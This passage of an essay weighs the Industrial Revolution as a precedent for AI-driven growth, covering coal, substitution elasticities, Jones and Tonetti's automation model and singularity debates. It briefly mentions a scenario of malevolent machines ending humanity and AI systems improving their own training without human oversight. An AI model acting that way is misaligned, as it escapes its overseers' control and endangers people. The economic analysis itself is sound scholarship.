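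Robinson also points out that the Glorious Revolution was one step in a long political change that included Tudor reforms in the 1530s and a law against monopolies in 1623. An early start therefore doesn't rule out political causes. The model doesn't test any particular cause, but it narrows the search to the decades around 1600, when printing had spread literacy, London was growing fast and English merchants were opening routes to Asia and America. Allen's theory fits this timing if early growth in trade produced the high wages that later made machines worth inventing.

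### How England escaped from land

England's population grew from about 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and its stock of capital also grew very quickly. With so many more people and machines on the same land, landowners should have been able to charge far higher rents, but rents rose only modestly.

In the model, landowners receive a share α of all output, so rents grow as fast as output if α doesn't change. If output triples while rents rise by only 60 percent, landowners who began with 54 percent of output end up with 29 percent. The tripling is hypothetical, but 0.54 and 0.29 are the estimates of α before 1760 and in 1860, so by this measure land lost almost half of its importance in a century.

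Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this mainly to coal. Before steam, most energy came from firewood, animals and people, and it took land to grow the wood, fodder and food. The figures below, which they take from the historian E. A. Wrigley, cover England and Wales.

| Year | Energy from coal (petajoules) | Energy from all other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
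| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, but people used it almost entirely for heat. The steam engine then turned heat into motion, which gave coal many more uses.

The model doesn't include coal directly, though, so it can't show how much of the change coal caused. Imports may also have held down rents, since Lancashire's mills spun American cotton and ships could bring food from abroad. To that extent, England still depended on land, including land in other countries.

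The fall in α greatly raised how rich people could become. As in the village with the new seed, steady progress can hold wages above their old level, but only up to a limit. If productivity grows by 6 percent a decade, wages eventually settle at about four times their original level if land is as important as it was before industry, and at about 19 times if it is as important as it was in 1860. The estimates also imply that population responds very slowly to higher wages, so wages could stay high for centuries before crowding brought them down.

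*Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay that applies these findings to AI, notes that the invention of farming, like the Industrial Revolution, greatly raised productivity, but it left people just as dependent on land. This helps explain why farming produced more people without making them richer.

### From replacing land to replacing labour

The numbers are easiest to follow if one input stays fixed while all the others double. Before industry, on the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, output was proportional to

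land^0.54 × capital^0.23 × labour^0.23.

If people and capital both double while land stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.46, or 1.38, so output per person falls by 31 percent. Once land no longer matters, doubling people and capital doubles output. The lower half of the table applies the same calculation to labour, using made-up weights and doubling machines while the number of people stays the same.

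| What stays fixed | Its weight | Output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, before 1760 | 0.54 | × 1.38 | × 0.69 |
| Land, 1860 | 0.29 | × 1.64 | × 0.82 |
| Land, if it did not matter | 0 | × 2 | × 1 |
| Labour, if it matters a great deal | 0.6 | × 1.32 | × 1.32 |
| Labour, if it matters little | 0.1 | × 1.87 | × 1.87 |
| Labour, if it did not matter | 0 | × 2 | × 2 |

Moving production away from land did not by itself make the average person richer, but it stopped population growth from making people poorer, so the gains from better technology and more capital could last. *Explosive growth from substitution* goes too far in claiming that this change would have produced the growth of the Industrial Revolution without any other gain in productivity. That may be nearly true of total output, but it is much less convincing for output per person. Moving production away from labour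 would be a more powerful change, because output could grow without any increase in the number of people sharing it.

Suppose machines worth 100 produce goods worth 40 a year. People put a quarter of this output, worth 10, into new machines, and machines worth 5 wear out. The stock of machines grows by 5 percent in the first year.

If labour has a weight of 0.6 and the number of workers is fixed, this growth soon fades. Each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less to output. Once output per machine has halved, new machines only replace the ones that wear out, and growth stops with output just 59 percent higher than at the start. If labour's weight is 0.1, growth stops only after output has risen 512-fold. If machines can do everything, it doesn't stop at all, and the growth rate is

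share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of machines − yearly wear.

With the numbers above, that is 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year. To reach 30 percent, people could reinvest half of all output in machines that produce 70 percent of their own value each year, or their full value in less than a year and a half. Growth would then depend on how fast machines can build more machines, so full automation alone would not guarantee explosive growth.

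### Machines that produce ideas

Growth in this example is exponential, but it would accelerate if the machines also improved technology. Davidson argues that advanced AI could have this effect. In his account, until about 1880, higher output led to a larger population, which produced more ideas and raised output further. AI that could replace researchers as well as other workers would restore this feedback, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

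Suppose each doubling of the machines in the last example also brings enough new ideas to raise output per machine by 10 percent. Growth rises from 5 percent to 6 percent after one doubling and to about 7 percent after two, but it takes about 80 years to reach 30 percent. Real feedback of this kind can therefore take a lifetime to have a dramatic effect. It would take much less time if ideas came more easily or the machines were more productive to begin with.

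Davidson bases part of his case on the long acceleration of world output, but the early evidence for it is poor. He also examines models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century. When he changes them to let capital replace labour very effectively, they typically predict explosive growth too. This argument is better because it doesn't rely on data from ancient history. But it depends almost entirely on the assumption that machines can replace labour so well, and tasks that machines can't do might hold back the rest.

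The economists in the largest recent survey that Davidson found forecast, on average, that world output per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, and each thought it 90 percent likely that the rate would stay below 5 percent. The survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about what they would expect if AI could replace labour.

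In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) focus on research. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Because AI does so little of the work at first, growth in the total looks almost normal until AI catches up with people, and then it jumps. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1. If human effort grows by 5 percent a year and AI's grows tenfold, the total rises from 101 to 115 in the first year, to 210 in the second and to 1,116 in the third.

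From this, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. Research effort that grows by 5 percent a year multiplies about 131-fold in a century. To grow as much in ten years, it would have to increase by 63 percent a year. If progress depends on proportional growth in research effort, as it does in Charles Jones's model, that rate would produce a century's progress in a decade. The growth in AI's capacity that they describe is far faster, which leaves a wide margin for error.

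They illustrate such a decade by compressing the last century into it. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first moon landing less than four years later. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission.

Their argument is stronger for ideas than for living standards, since a decade could bring a century's worth of discoveries but much less than a century's worth of economic growth. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. People also have to build things before a new idea makes them richer. A century of growth at 2 percent a year multiplies income about sevenfold, and doing that in ten years would take growth of 22 percent a year.

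### How closely does AI resemble coal?

Coal mostly replaced one thing, energy from the land. Labour is much harder to replace because people do many different things, including nursing, plumbing, teaching and deciding what a company should make. *Explosive growth from substitution* treats this as the main weakness in the comparison between coal and AI. People might still be needed to make and run AI, to do work that complements it, or to provide services such as health care, on which people spend more as they become richer.

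Each new use of steam needed a new machine, such as a pump, a loom or a locomotive, whereas a single AI system can learn many kinds of work. Doing a variety of tasks therefore gives workers less protection against general-purpose AI than against specialised machines. For physical work, AI still needs robots that are cheap and reliable enough.

Even an AI system that works without supervision may depend on a lot of labour. Engineers design its chips, factory workers make them, builders put up the data centres and power companies supply the electricity. The essay therefore proposes measuring what share of the whole supply chain's income goes to workers, and whether that share is falling. AI would resemble coal most closely if it became a large part of the economy and its supply chain needed little labour.

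The speed of the change could differ even more than its extent. Coal took 150 years to go from half of Britain's energy to nine tenths, and each steam engine had to be built separately. Once an AI system is trained, its owner can run it on as many suitable chips as they can obtain. If chips were the only other input, AI could spread far faster than steam did.

Factories, power stations and electricity grids still take years to build. In the example with 30 percent growth, a new machine starts producing the year after people pay for it. If each machine takes another three years to build, growth falls to about 17 percent a year, even though the finished machines are just as productive. That would still be far above anything in the record, so construction delays are a good reason to doubt an overnight transformation but not to expect 2 percent growth to continue.

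Many people who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution have much slower growth in mind. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) model a future in which AI has an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Growth in output per person rises to 4.1 percent a year by 2100, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. This fits the British record at least as well as a forecast of 30 percent does. Growth in British income per person rose from 0.26 percent a year before 1820 to 1.1 percent over the next fifty years. The same increase in percentage points would raise today's 2 percent to about 2.8 percent, and the same proportional increase would raise it to about 8.5 percent.

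### What happened to rents, and what could happen to wages

When land lost almost half of its importance, landowners' share of output shrank, but output grew so much that rents still rose a little. The same could happen to wages. If workers' share of output fell from 60 to 20 percent, total wages would stay the same if output tripled and would rise if output grew more.

Draught animals had a similar experience at first. Their share of the energy supply in England and Wales fell from about 15 percent in 1750 to 3 percent in 1850, but the amount of energy they supplied rose by half because a bigger economy had more for them to haul. Their numbers collapsed in the twentieth century, once lorries and tractors could do the remaining work. Workers might also do well while machines replace only some of their tasks, then do badly once machines can do nearly all of them.

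If a machine can do all of someone's job, an employer has little reason to pay that person more than the machine costs. Suppose the cost of the machine's work falls by 75 percent while the goods that workers buy become 50 percent cheaper. The highest wage a worker could earn would then buy half as much as before. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that AI should push wages to zero only if something like natural resources stays scarce. That seems too strong, because wages could fall without any shortage of resources if machines get cheaper faster than other goods do.

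A shortage of resources would make things worse, as English history shows. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute Engels' pause, when wages lagged behind output, to rapid population growth on a fixed amount of land rather than to the owners of capital taking the gains. Allen also came to think that wages would not have stagnated in this period without population growth, though he gives capital a role too. On this reading, the period is poor evidence that machines lowered wages. But machines that can do everything a worker does would affect wages in much the same way as a larger population.

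Suppose land and other natural resources have a weight of 0.1 and human and machine workers together have a weight of 0.9. Each time the combined workforce doubles, output rises by 87 percent and wages fall by 7 percent. After five doublings, output is almost 23 times as large and wages are 29 percent lower. A 41 percent improvement in technology would return wages to their original level. Without it, people who own land or machines could become very rich, while anyone who lives on wages alone would be poorer.

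## Why has growth stayed near 2 percent since 1870, and would AI be held back too?

Growth has probably stayed near 2 percent because every great invention so far has taken over only part of the work, and the part left to people has continued to limit total output. AI will run into the same limit as long as people still have to do a large share of the work. Economists disagree about how long that will be and how much the remaining human work limits output.

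The steady growth since 1870 is the strongest alternative to the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI. It is recent, the data are good, and it spans several technologies that people at the time thought were at least as important as AI seems now.

### A century and a half at the same pace

Income per person in the United States grew 1.9 percent a year between 1870 and 2024, rising about 18-fold. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was still experimenting with electric light. Fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and city life, and antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who finds that apparently none of these inventions changed the long-run growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay for the *Journal of Economic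 Perspectives*, Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

Wynne and Derr chart this record and extend it to 2050 with four lines. An orange line continues the old trend. A green line adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for ten years, which would leave income in 2050 about 3 percent, or a few thousand dollars, above the trend. A red line shows a benign singularity, in which machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. A purple line shows one in which the machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out.

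Wynne and Derr think the green line is more reasonable than either singularity. They call the red and purple lines hypothetical and give no estimate to support them, so these lines illustrate what people mean by a singularity but are not evidence for or against one. The orange line is based on 150 years of data, but it is still an extrapolation that assumes AI will affect growth in much the same way as electricity and computers did.

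In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones suggests that great inventions may have kept growth steady when it would otherwise have slowed. If new ideas get harder to find, growth would have drifted down without electricity, engines and semiconductors, and AI may be the next invention that keeps it at 2 percent for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. Nobody can test it directly, because we can't observe how the American economy would have grown without electricity. The record does show that a technology can improve enormously without speeding up economic growth.

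But all of those technologies left plenty of work for people to do. Growth since 1870 is therefore good evidence about AI that takes over some of the work, but much weaker evidence about AI that could take over nearly all of it.

### Why a free input adds so little

A weak link is a task that production can't do without and that limits total output when other tasks become cheap. Michael Kremer named his theory of weak links after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather made these rubber seals brittle, they leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Jobs have weak links too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the many tasks they do besides reading scans.

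How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At 0, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Output stays finite at any value below 1, however plentiful one input becomes, but at 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one input would make output unlimited.

An elasticity of one half is easy to work with, because the tasks then behave like the legs of a journey. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so picture a trip of 100 minutes in which the software leg takes two. If that leg becomes instantaneous, the trip takes 98 minutes, and a traveller can make 100/98 as many trips as before, or 2 percent more. In general, making a share s of the economy free multiplies output by

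1 / (1 − s).

For any other elasticity σ below 1, the multiplier is this number raised to the power σ / (1 − σ). A lower elasticity makes the gains much smaller:

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | × 1.02 | × 1.009 | × 1.005 |
| One third | × 1.5 | × 1.19 | × 1.11 |
| Half | × 2 | × 1.35 | × 1.19 |
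| 95% | × 20 | × 3.6 | × 2.1 |
| 99% | × 100 | × 7.2 | × 3.2 |

As a rough guess, employers spend a third of the economy's output on cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer. If AI did all of it for free and the elasticity were one half, output would rise by 50 percent. If that rise were spread over a decade, growth would be about 4 percentage points a year higher during the decade and then fall back. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones with a smaller gain, in which replacing half of all inputs raises output by only 19 percent, which matches the last column of the table.

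The same formula gives slow gains at first and a sharp rise at the end. Suppose that AI makes another 1 percent of the original economy free every year, with an elasticity of one half. Output doubles after 50 years, again after another 25 and again after another 12.5, and becomes infinite in year 100. Growth from this source is 1 percent a year at the start, 2 percent in year 50, 10 percent in year 90 and over 30 percent in year 97. This is the same hyperbolic curve as von Foerster's, but with a different cause. Someone living through the first 50 years would see nothing unusual. But if automation stopped permanently at 95 percent, the gain from it would stop at 20 times the original output.

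The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the people and machines that used to do the free tasks add nothing to output elsewhere. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, making the tasks in half of the economy free would quadruple output instead of doubling it. Programmers can't quickly become electricians, so the gain should lie between the two, and closer to fourfold if people have decades to retrain.

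The elasticity is uncertain, but there is decent evidence that it has been below 1. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below 1, and the preferred estimate in one review is 0.3. Computers' share of American business income also suggests a value below 1. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept multiplying. With an elasticity above 1, that share should have grown as computers became cheaper and more plentiful.

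### What automation has done since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use this idea to work out how much past growth came from automation. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks. A machine or a worker can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. Machines and workers both improve, each at their own rate.

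Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People evolved to walk and see over millions of years but did not evolve to do long division, so they are slow and expensive at arithmetic, and machines took it over early.

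One of their results is that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. If machines improve at the task 3.6 percent a year faster than people do, and wages and machine prices stay the same, the machine does the job for half the worker's cost after 20 years.

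The model offers an explanation of steady growth. When labour's share of income is stable, growth in output per worker is roughly

(yearly share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate) / (1 − σ) + other improvements.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, that decline contributes 2.4 percentage points a year to growth, roughly all of the growth the economy achieved. On this account, electricity and computers didn't raise the growth rate because they only kept automation going at its usual pace. To speed up growth, AI would have to lead firms to automate a larger share of the remaining tasks each year.

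Because "other improvements" is defined as whatever is left over, the close match does not test the model. The small size of the remainder is more informative. Jones and Tonetti find that, across the sectors they study, machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. The gap is 3.6 points for private business as a whole and 9.5 points for the computer industry.

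They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had stopped giving them new tasks. If automation had frozen in 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since then. If it had frozen in 1987, car makers would have lost 57 percent of their later productivity growth, and retailers and software publishers half. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. That share depends on the definition, because automation explains none of the growth if one counts only the moment when machines take over a task, but most of it if one counts everything they do afterwards.

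Jones and Tonetti's estimates of how many tasks firms have automated are the least reliable part of their work. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. They call this measurement "heroic" and test how much their results depend on it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In software, the method could no longer rule out that people improved faster than machines. That is hard to believe, but the finding that the gap is at least 3 points is much less secure than it looks.

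### From 2.3 to 13 percent growth in 2040

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback between output and ideas that Davidson describes, and let it speed up automation too. They run the model once assuming that machines everywhere keep improving as they have in private business since 1950, and once assuming that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In his slides from May, Jones gives newer figures for both scenarios and calls the faster one "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

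| Scenario | Growth in 2040 | Income per person in 2040 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| History continues (March) | 2.2% | 3% above the old trend | 13% above it in 2060 |
| History continues (May) | 2.3% | 4% above | 15% above in 2060 |
| All machines improve like computers (March) | 9.6% | 2.4 times the old trend | infinite by about 2060 |
| Moore's Law everywhere (May) | 13.0% | 3.2 times | 23.5 times in 2050 |

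Even the slow scenario is more optimistic than some forecasts from a few years ago. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used early studies of AI in the workplace to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon questioned some of his choices and put the figure at 0.7 points.

The two fast scenarios begin in 2020 with growth of 4.2 and 4.7 percent a year, but American income per person grew much more slowly than that in the early 2020s. The mechanism could still be right, but growth would have to start accelerating soon to come anywhere near 13 percent in 2040.

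What happens in the long run depends on how strongly extra output leads, through research and automation, to still more output. If the strength of this feedback is below 1, growth eventually settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and the excess over 1 plays the same part as B in Roodman's equation. The feedback strength in the fast scenario of March is about 2. In the slow scenario it is 0.95, and growth settles at

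0.95 × population growth / (1 − 0.95).

With population growing by 1 percent a year, that means a final growth rate of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes more than a century to reach it. A feedback strength of 0.90 would give 9 percent, so a small error in the calibration greatly changes the final growth rate.

An earlier draft shows how easily this can happen. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and a larger gap between machines and people. Their feedback strength was then 1.40, so growth would eventually explode. In their slides from the same month, income becomes infinite after about 178 years. By March they had lowered the elasticity to 0.3 and recalibrated the model, and growth no longer exploded in their central case. Their forecast for 2040 changed little, from 4 percent above the old trend to 3 percent. As long as machines keep improving at their historical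 pace, the prediction of slow gains over the next few decades is fairly robust, but the predictions about the distant future are not.

Jones and Tonetti also consider two ways automation could end. If people always have to do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. Nearly all income then goes to workers, because human work is the only thing still scarce. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes and the workers' share falls to zero. In the slow scenario, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so even after a long period of modest growth, people would have little evidence of which path they were on.

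### Will the old bottlenecks still bind?

Critics of the model mostly accept its account of the past. Their quarrel is with using the last 70 years to set its numbers for the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes:

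- In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, firms have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks.
- The model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves everything else.
- AI may help scientists combine old results and choose better experiments, which would change how quickly research produces ideas.
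- AI that works like an employee could count as a new kind of labour, and its owners could add to it far faster than a human population grows.
- Better machines may help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them.

Jones and Tonetti assume that whenever the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort yields only a quarter as many new ones. If it yielded half as many, the model's equations imply that the feedback strength in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, roughly its level in the January draft, where infinite income was still 178 years away. If ideas stopped getting harder to find at all, the feedback strength would rise to about 2.9, well above its level in the fast scenario. So AI would have to make research much easier to bring an explosion within a lifetime.

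The incentive to work on bottlenecks is real, but it isn't new and hasn't always brought quick results. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since the American military's robot race of 2005. The suggestion about digital employees is the most damaging to the model, because the model's slow growth comes from the slow improvement of human labour. But digital employees would relieve the cognitive bottlenecks first, and people or machines would still have to do physical work such as wiring houses. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

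The investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor says the missing ingredient for faster growth is robots that can do general physical labour as well as a typical person. He expects them by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show how general-purpose AI affects the rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that they expect people to keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten, rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. He predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at any of these jobs that growth depends on.

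By the growth equation above, growth of 30 percent a year would require firms to automate about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year if the elasticity is 0.3, and 24 percent if it is 0.2. That is at least 12 times the historical rate, and the tasks left to people would halve roughly every three years instead of every 40. Software might change at that pace. Physical work is harder to speed up because firms would have to build the robots as well as design them. The blogger's case therefore depends on his claim that progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

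He also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This seems wrong, or at least hasty, because he expects energy to become a limit after 2030, and the formula works the same way whether the scarce input is labour or energy. The scarce input could grow faster, though, because people can build power stations far more quickly than they can double the number of skilled workers. An economy limited by energy could therefore still grow much faster than today's.

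The blogger thinks the arrival date of such robots explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. But Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Better benchmark scores alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. Measuring how many tasks firms hand over completely to AI, and how much output rises when they do, would help more.

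Weak links don't rule out a singularity in theory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, discusses the work of Jones and Tonetti alongside a 2026 model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones himself thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. He expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, but he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

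Living standards could rise faster than income in the meantime. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI will speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and give people now alive several more decades of good health. But medical research has weak links of its own, such as trials that take years because a treatment's effects on patients take that long to appear.

AI may cause harm before the weak links in the economy are fixed, because an attacker has to break only one link, while output depends on all of them. Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had made the average person much richer.

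## Does a precedent for faster growth support the stronger claim of a singularity?

A precedent for faster growth only weakly supports the claim of a singularity. In the Industrial Revolution, growth settled at a much higher rate and the world changed in ways earlier generations could not foresee. But it involved neither infinite growth nor machines that design better machines, which is what many people now mean by a singularity.

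The idea of a singularity began as a claim about accelerating progress, and machine intelligence became part of it later. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins with the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann saying that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching a singularity, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965, the intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge declared the singularity inevitable in 1983, adding that the process that would produce it was unpredictable and "not important". In 1993 he named Good's explosion as one route to it and competition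 as a reason nobody would hold back. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then made the singularity part of a law of exponential progress going back to the Big Bang, and predicted that it would arrive in the mid-2040s.

### The Industrial Revolution against the three senses

Industrial growth never approached infinity. In the United States, it has stayed near 2 percent a year since 1870. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anyone working on the subject expects literally infinite growth. A curve that reaches infinity may still describe part of a process well, as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. But the Industrial Revolution does not fit even this looser description, because growth in the leading economies rose and then held steady.

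Ord also shows that infinity is harder to reach than the usual equations imply. Those equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in rounds, because one system helps to build the next and that takes time. In a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. The model reaches infinity only because the rounds get shorter and shorter, with no minimum length. If every round takes at least a month, at most 120 of them fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Kurzweil himself doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

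The Industrial Revolution is a much better precedent for a singularity if the word means a point beyond which people can't predict. Malthus expected too little growth because he described the old economy just as England was leaving it, while Adams expected far too much even with a century of industry to study. But people also regularly fail to predict share prices and elections, so failed forecasts aren't enough to show a singularity. Vinge meant something stronger, a world run by minds that ours can't follow. The Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for that, because although nobody in 1750 foresaw the telegraph, an engineer from 1850 could have explained it to them.

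No machine of the period improved itself, though there were feedback loops. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools. But every better design came from a person, and better engines did not make engineers more intelligent. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) offers another candidate by describing markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems, which process information and coordinate millions of people. That description is fair, but it doesn't give Good's argument a precedent, because people redesigned these institutions at human speed, and no ministry became good enough at designing ministries to make its successors improve faster and faster.

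### Has the singularity already happened?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks it has. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the end of 1918. He goes through what people expect of a singularity and ticks off every item:

- exponential growth of technology that defeats long-range prediction
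- a disorienting transformation of human life
- the end of old limits of space and time
- an embrace of the fusion of people and machines
- vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control, by which he means markets and bureaucracies
- a drive in those systems to absorb more and more of the world

The list describes well how a singularity would feel to people living through it, but it leaves out Good's mechanism. Shalizi also says that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way we experience intelligence. He has therefore shown that the nineteenth century fits much of the popular description of a singularity, but not that an intelligence explosion has a precedent.

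His end date also fits some places better than others, since the average East Asian was hardly richer in 1950 than in 1820. *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (DeLong 2013) treats the change as unfinished. In Brad DeLong's account, the nineteenth century opened up the possibilities and the twentieth set the patterns, but only 5 percent of the world's people lived in countries with incomes above $40,000 a head when it was written. In a newer introduction to the essay, he dates the real singularity to 1776–1914 and suspects that we may never again see so profound a change happen so quickly. He gives no argument for that suspicion, and someone in 1700 could have thought the same about farming and been wrong.

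People can use Shalizi's claim in two opposite ways. They can use it to show that such breaks are real, and the income record bears this out. They can also use it as reassurance, because if the singularity is behind us, then people can live through one and govern what comes after. Shalizi now leans towards a version of the second use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, he and the political scientist Henry Farrell call AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution", so he evidently no longer considers that revolution over. They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, as a new way of compressing information about society that will solve some problems and create others. They want social scientists and computer scientists to study it together, and governments to coordinate as they did in earlier stages.

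The computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi reaches a similar view but rejects Shalizi's label. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), he argues that no past transition was a strict singularity. He reviews writing, printing, the Black Death, the Columbian exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that societies eventually absorbed each into new norms and institutions. The Industrial Revolution broke the old ceiling on growth, but it came in waves and stayed within political and resource limits. He does not infer that AI must follow the same pattern. He expects its typical effects to be governable but thinks its worst risks may not be. His signs of a real break include AI systems that improve their own training without human oversight, and change that overwhelms labour markets, schools and law within months instead of years.

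This reassurance depends partly on whose point of view we take. Makrehchi says that evolving states and markets absorbed the Columbian exchange. European states did, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it, and most of the people of the Americas died. People who live before such a change may take no comfort from the fact that somebody can govern the world after it.

Faster change would also leave less time for governments to respond. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, some 70 years after the Industrial Revolution is usually said to have begun. If AI compressed a century of technical progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the equivalent delay would be seven years. The nineteenth century is decent evidence that people can govern a break that takes several generations, but it provides little evidence about whether they can govern a faster one.

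### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

Kurzweil once turned the singularity into a forecast of economic growth. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, largely avoids such numbers, but a 2001 essay included them in a passage he dropped from later printings. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes the passage. Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than the 3.5 percent a year that policymakers then took as the limit, and that its underlying growth would continue "at a double exponential rate". He expected recessions to be shallow and short.

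From 2002 to 2024, yearly growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The worst recession since the 1930s came in between. Computers did keep improving very quickly, so the mistake was expecting better computers to speed up growth despite the weak links between the two.

In 2024 Kurzweil replied that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products, many of which are free. He valued the time Americans spend on social media at more than $1 trillion a year, while GDP records only some $36 billion in advertising revenue. He has a point, but the missing value is too small to make the forecast correct. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of American output at the time. If all of it had appeared over fifteen years, counting it would have raised annual growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points, leaving growth still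 well below 3.5 percent.

His failure counts against predicting growth from a curve of computing power, but it doesn't refute the intelligence explosion, which he didn't expect yet. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives his dates as 2010 for supercomputers with human computing capacity, 2030 for uploading minds and 2045 for the singularity.

### Thorstad's objection

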